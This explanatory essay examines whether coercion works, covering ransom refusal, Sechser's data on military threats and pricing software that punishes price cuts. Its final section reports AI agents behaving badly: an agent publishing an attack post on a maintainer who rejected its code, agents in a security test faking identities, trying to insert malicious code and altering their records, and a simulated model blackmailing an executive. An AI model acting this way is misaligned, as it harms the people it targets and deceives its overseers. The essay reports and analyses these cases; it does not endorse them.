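Governments that refuse to pay ransoms hope to make kidnapping unprofitable. In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) tested whether concessions encourage more kidnappings by comparing three groups of countries that differed in how often they made them. Their statistical model assumes that kidnappings occur at an average rate that can change at particular dates. Between 2001 and 2013, terrorists' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. From 1978 to 2013, the increase was 26% to 57%.

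Even if these estimates are right, refusing to pay may not save lives. Suppose that terrorists kidnap 10 citizens a year from a country that never pays, and that paying would raise the number to between 16.4 and 18.7. Refusal then prevents six to nine kidnappings a year. But if a third of hostages die when their government refuses and a tenth die when it pays, refusal leads to 3.3 deaths a year and paying leads to fewer than two. Refusal reduces deaths only if hostages are less than 1.64 to 1.87 times as likely to die when their government refuses as when it pays. The calculation leaves out other attacks that the ransoms may fund.

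The estimates are open to doubt because nobody assigned the countries their policies at random. Following each group over time helps account for fixed differences between countries. It helps less with changes such as a new war, which could both increase kidnappings and give a government more reasons to bargain.

Two years before the study appeared, Brian Jenkins, a terrorism expert at the RAND Corporation, called the evidence that refusal deters kidnappers "meager and unconvincing", The Times of Israel reported. He still thought states had sound reasons to refuse, whether or not refusing prevents future kidnappings. For example, a government might not want terrorists to choose its foreign policy or decide which prisoners it releases.

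Refusing to pay ransoms may be a poor deterrent because many kidnappers want something besides money. *Four Myths About Ransoms*, a 2015 opinion piece in favour of paying, points out that most terrorist kidnappings begin with political demands, and that ransom is often a fallback. Islamic State held 17 hostages in Syria for months before asking for any money. It reportedly asked for 100 million euros for one of them, the American journalist James Foley, which the essay takes as a sign that the group wasn't very interested in being paid.

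A kidnapper who wants publicity gains even if the government refuses to pay, and one who seizes people without knowing their nationality can't take their government's policy into account. The United States has long had a policy of making no concessions, yet when the 2016 study appeared, it had more kidnapping victims since 2001 than any other country, 84 in all. Supporters of the policy reply that there would have been many more if the government had paid.

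Ransomware gangs are mostly after money, so refusing to pay should in principle work better against them. But an extra attack may cost very little. If each attack costs a gang $1,000 and a payment brings in $100,000, attacking remains profitable until fewer than 1% of victims pay. If half of all victims obeyed a ban on payments, the gang's income would halve, but attacks would still be profitable. A fall in total payments is therefore weak evidence that refusal deters attacks. The number of attempted attacks would be better evidence, as long as victims report attacks as often as before.

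### Military threats between states

Schelling distinguished threats meant to prevent an action from *compellent* threats, which demand that the target change something. Compellent threats are easier to study, because a target that gives in has to do something visible. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) collects 210 cases in which one or more states explicitly demanded a material change from another and threatened military force. It leaves out threats made during a war and cases where a state seized what it wanted before making any demand.

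He counted a threat as a success only if the target fully met the demand without being forced:

| Threats | Number | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 210 | 41.4% |
| Challenger spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Challenger didn't spend more | 47 | 59.6% |
| Only the challenger had nuclear weapons | 33 | 18.2% |
| Challenger had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 45.8% |
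| Challenger also moved troops or made another show of force | 162 | 50.0% |
| No show of force | 48 | 12.5% |

By this measure, the American threat against Iraq in 1990 failed. Saddam Hussein refused to leave Kuwait, and the United States and its allies drove his army out. The United States got what it had demanded, but only by fighting the war that the threat was meant to prevent.

Surprisingly, stronger states succeeded less often. Sechser suggests that a target worries more about its reputation when the state threatening it is strong. Suppose a neighbour demands land worth 10 to the target, and the target would lose 25 in a war. If the neighbour is weak and could only make such a demand once, the target loses less by giving in. A strong neighbour's threat is believable, but the target can't trust it to stop after one demand. It might return with two more of the same size, so the target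 could eventually lose 30 by giving in and would do better to fight now.

The way cases enter the data could also explain the result. Suppose a strong state and a weak one each want something from 100 other states. Sixty give the strong state what it wants when asked. It threatens the other 40, and 15 give in, a success rate of 37.5%. Only ten give the weak state what it wants without a threat. It threatens the 50 others it thinks are most likely to give in, and 30 do, a success rate of 60%. The strong state gets its way with 75 states and the weak one with only 40, but the weak state has the higher success rate in data that include only threats.

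These made-up rates are close to the real ones, so selection alone could produce a gap of that size. Sechser's simple comparisons can't show whether the gap comes from selection or from targets' fear of further demands. If fear is the cause, a strong state could succeed more often by binding itself not to make further demands. If selection is the cause, its threats may already work as well as they can.

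The nuclear comparison is weaker still, because it rests on six successes in 33 cases. The challenger plausibly hinted at using nuclear weapons in only one of the six, a Soviet threat against France during the Suez crisis of 1956. Sechser also cites a conflicting 2009 study by Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal, which found that states with a nuclear advantage win crises more often.

A show of force may make a threat more credible, because moving an army is expensive and a bluffing government might not do it. But a government that mobilises probably also cares more about the dispute, and might have succeeded without mobilising. The data don't show how much the mobilisation itself added.

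Some political scientists expect democracies to make more credible threats, because voters can punish a leader who backs down in public. Schelling described a similar tactic, in which negotiators stir up public opinion so that they can't retreat. Sechser found no sign of this advantage. Threats by democracies succeeded 40.0% of the time and threats by other states 42.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. Perhaps foreign governments don't expect voters to punish a retreat, or perhaps democratic leaders are careful not to commit themselves in public.

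Some threats in Sechser's data may not have been sincere attempts to win a concession. A government can make demands so harsh that it expects the target to refuse, then use the refusal as an excuse for war. Austria's ultimatum to Serbia in July 1914, which predates the data, seems to have been such a threat. Sechser kept doubtful cases in because insincerity is often obvious only after the target has had to decide.

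States can also disagree about who is making a demand. In the 1950s the United States threatened China to protect Taiwan. Americans saw this as defending the status quo. Lebow and Stein argued, as Sechser notes, that China saw the same threat as forcing it to accept an unnatural division of the country. Like the two farmers on the canal, each side could regard the other as the aggressor. Sechser avoids deciding who is right by asking only whether a threat demands a change in the material facts, such as who holds a piece of land.

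### Pricing software that punishes price cuts

Online shops and petrol stations increasingly set prices with software that can watch a rival's price and respond within minutes. In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, an economics working paper, Brown and MacKay (2025) model how a shop with such software could push a slower rival into charging more. In their model, the threat works well enough that the shop never has to carry it out.

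Suppose the rival sets its price once a day and the shop's software can respond immediately. In Brown and MacKay's example, the software charges 1.93 as long as the rival charges 2.15. If the rival charges anything else, the software switches to whatever price earns its owner the most. A rival that cut its price to 1.31 would earn 1.29 if the software didn't respond. But the software would drop its own price to 1.10 and win back customers, leaving the rival with 0.75. The rival therefore charges 2.15, which earns it 0.76, because no other price would earn it more.

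Products have no production cost in this example. The buyers' gain is what the purchases are worth to them minus what they pay, which follows from the model's demand formula:

| | Ordinary competition | Cartel | Coercion by the fast shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast shop's price | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.93 |
| Slow rival's price | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.15 |
| Fast shop's profit | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.21 |
| Slow rival's profit | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
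| Buyers' gain | 2.25 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Total | 3.75 | 3.00 | 2.94 |

Compared with ordinary competition, coercion brings the fast shop an extra 0.46 and the rival an extra 0.01. Buyers lose 1.28, slightly more than they would lose to a cartel. The remaining 0.81 goes to no one, because high prices put people off purchases they would have valued. Buyers would be better off if the shop carried out its threat, since the punishment is a price cut.

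Strictly speaking, the shop is giving a warning rather than making a threat, because matching a price cut is already its most profitable response. But it does need commitment to make its promise believable. While the rival charges 2.15, the shop could drop its price to 1.38 and earn about 1.44 instead of 1.21. A rival that expected this wouldn't raise its price. A shop that leaves the same pricing rule in place for weeks can't make that cut each morning.

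Speed and commitment together raise prices far more than either does alone. The competitive price is 1. With instant responses but no lasting commitment, the fast shop charges 1.05 and its rival 1.14. With lasting commitment but no speed advantage, those prices are reversed. With both, prices roughly double from the competitive level.

The rival doesn't need to know how the software will respond, although Brown and MacKay first assume that it does. They also model a rival that knows nothing about the software and moves its price in whichever direction has been earning more. The software in this model follows a simpler rule, keeping its own price at a fixed proportion of the rival's. Price cuts then earn the rival little, because the software cuts too, and the rival's price drifts up to 1.73. In a revised version of the paper, they report simulations in which a rival that learns its prices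 quickly ends up at the coercive outcome.

Competition weakens the effect gradually. In one version of the example, the fast shop can still push prices 18% above the competitive level against ten slower rivals. All this assumes that the shop chooses its rule well and that the rivals don't buy equally fast software.

Simulated pricing software can also learn to punish price cuts without being programmed to. In an early demonstration published in 2020 by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, algorithms that learned by trial and error settled on prices above the competitive level and punished a rival that undercut them. Both sides used the same kind of algorithm and moved at the same speed, unlike in Brown and MacKay's work, where one rival was slower. John Asker and colleagues later showed that the result depends on how the algorithms learn, since some versions end up at competitive prices.

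Real markets have the features of Brown and MacKay's model. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) found that some online retailers change prices more often than others and respond automatically to rivals. Some large retailers updated prices once a week, and others did so several times an hour. In a 2023 lawsuit, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Amazon responds automatically to other shops' price changes. The commission said Amazon had estimated that it could detect price changes on thousands of popular products within hours, almost anywhere on the internet.

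Stephanie Assad and colleagues found in 2024 that German petrol stations changed prices more often and charged more after adopting pricing software. David Byrne and colleagues studied a petrol retailer that, after a legal settlement, could no longer see and answer rivals' price changes quickly. They concluded that prices are higher when some retailers can respond faster than others.

Higher prices fit Brown and MacKay's account, but they also fit software that colludes or simply predicts demand better. To tell these apart, a researcher could compare the fast and slow sellers. If both make similar products at similar cost, a cartel would charge the same for each. Under strong coercion, the slow seller would charge more than the fast one and earn much less.

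If the model is right, a regulator could lower prices by limiting how quickly software may respond to rivals, even if sellers kept their pricing rules for months. Online marketplaces could impose such limits too, since they control how often their sellers can change prices. But Brown and MacKay show that a marketplace that puts its sellers' profits first does better by letting some sellers change prices faster than others. Buyers pay the higher prices but have no part in the exchange between the two shops, and may never learn that one is coercing the other.

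### AI agents that meet a refusal

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected the code. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, noted at the time that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh. According to 404 Media, the post accused him of "gatekeeping" and of deciding that AI agents weren't welcome as contributors. The agent later posted an apology.

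An important question is whether a person told the agent to write the attack. The Decoder reported that the agent's operator later came forward anonymously and described the project as a "social experiment". *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) reproduces the operator's statement and the file of instructions that defined the agent's personality. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before the agent published it. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. After the post drew complaints, the operator told it to "act more professional", but left it running for six days.

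The instruction file contained no order to attack anyone, and one of its rules was not to be an asshole. But it also described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right and not to let anybody intimidate it. The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when the line about not standing down had appeared. Either the operator wrote combative instructions, or the agent gradually made its own instructions more combative.

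Shambaugh gave a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a person was posing as an agent. He cites 59 hours of continuous activity as evidence of autonomy, along with long posts that appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them. However, the operator is anonymous, could have invented the statement and the file, and has not published full logs. People do pose as agents, and Shambaugh cites an early study that attributed about 54% of activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to humans.

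If the agent did act alone, it punished a refusal but made no threat, because it never told Shambaugh what would happen if he rejected the code. Shambaugh thinks it was trying to shame him into accepting. It may instead have imitated the angry posts people write after similar disputes, which is one of the ways Macé and colleagues expected training to produce vengeful behaviour. The agent also gave up almost nothing by writing the post, so the case can't show whether an agent would give up something it values to punish someone.

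We also can't tell from a single case how common such behaviour is. An agent that accepts a rejection and moves on to another project doesn't make the news. To estimate a rate, somebody would have to collect a large sample of agents' rejected contributions and check what each agent did next.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity test 122 times with several models and found that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of the runs. Of the 19 actions it catalogued, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into another open-source project and created several fake identities to win the reviewers' approval. After someone challenged it, the agent altered its earlier records and considered continuing under a new identity (Liu and Gold, *AI agents fake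 identities, target real people in new security incident*, 2026).

AISI ran the agents itself, so much more is known about human direction here than in Shambaugh's case. AISI described the deception as unprompted, and nobody told the agent to deceive the reviewers. But the testers had given it a hacking task and internet access and had lowered its safeguards. Anthropic objected that the prompts set no specific restrictions on how the agent could use the internet, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI’s agents created fake online profiles to target real people*. AISI said that most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so they shouldn't count as 19 independent cases. The attempts failed, and AISI found no real-world harm.

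The agent pressured people by deceiving them, rather than by threatening to harm them if they refused. The best-known cases of AI systems making such threats were simulations. In one, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional executive in 96 of 100 runs, according to *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame. The researchers had deliberately left the model few alternatives, so the rate is weak evidence about everyday use. Several later Anthropic models never attempted blackmail in the same test, although Anthropic warned that they might have learned about the test beforehand.

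Public reports don't yet seem to include a well-documented case of a deployed agent that made a demand, threatened a penalty and then inflicted it when the target refused. Many successful threats would probably go unreported, because a victim who has paid to keep a secret has little reason to disclose the threat.
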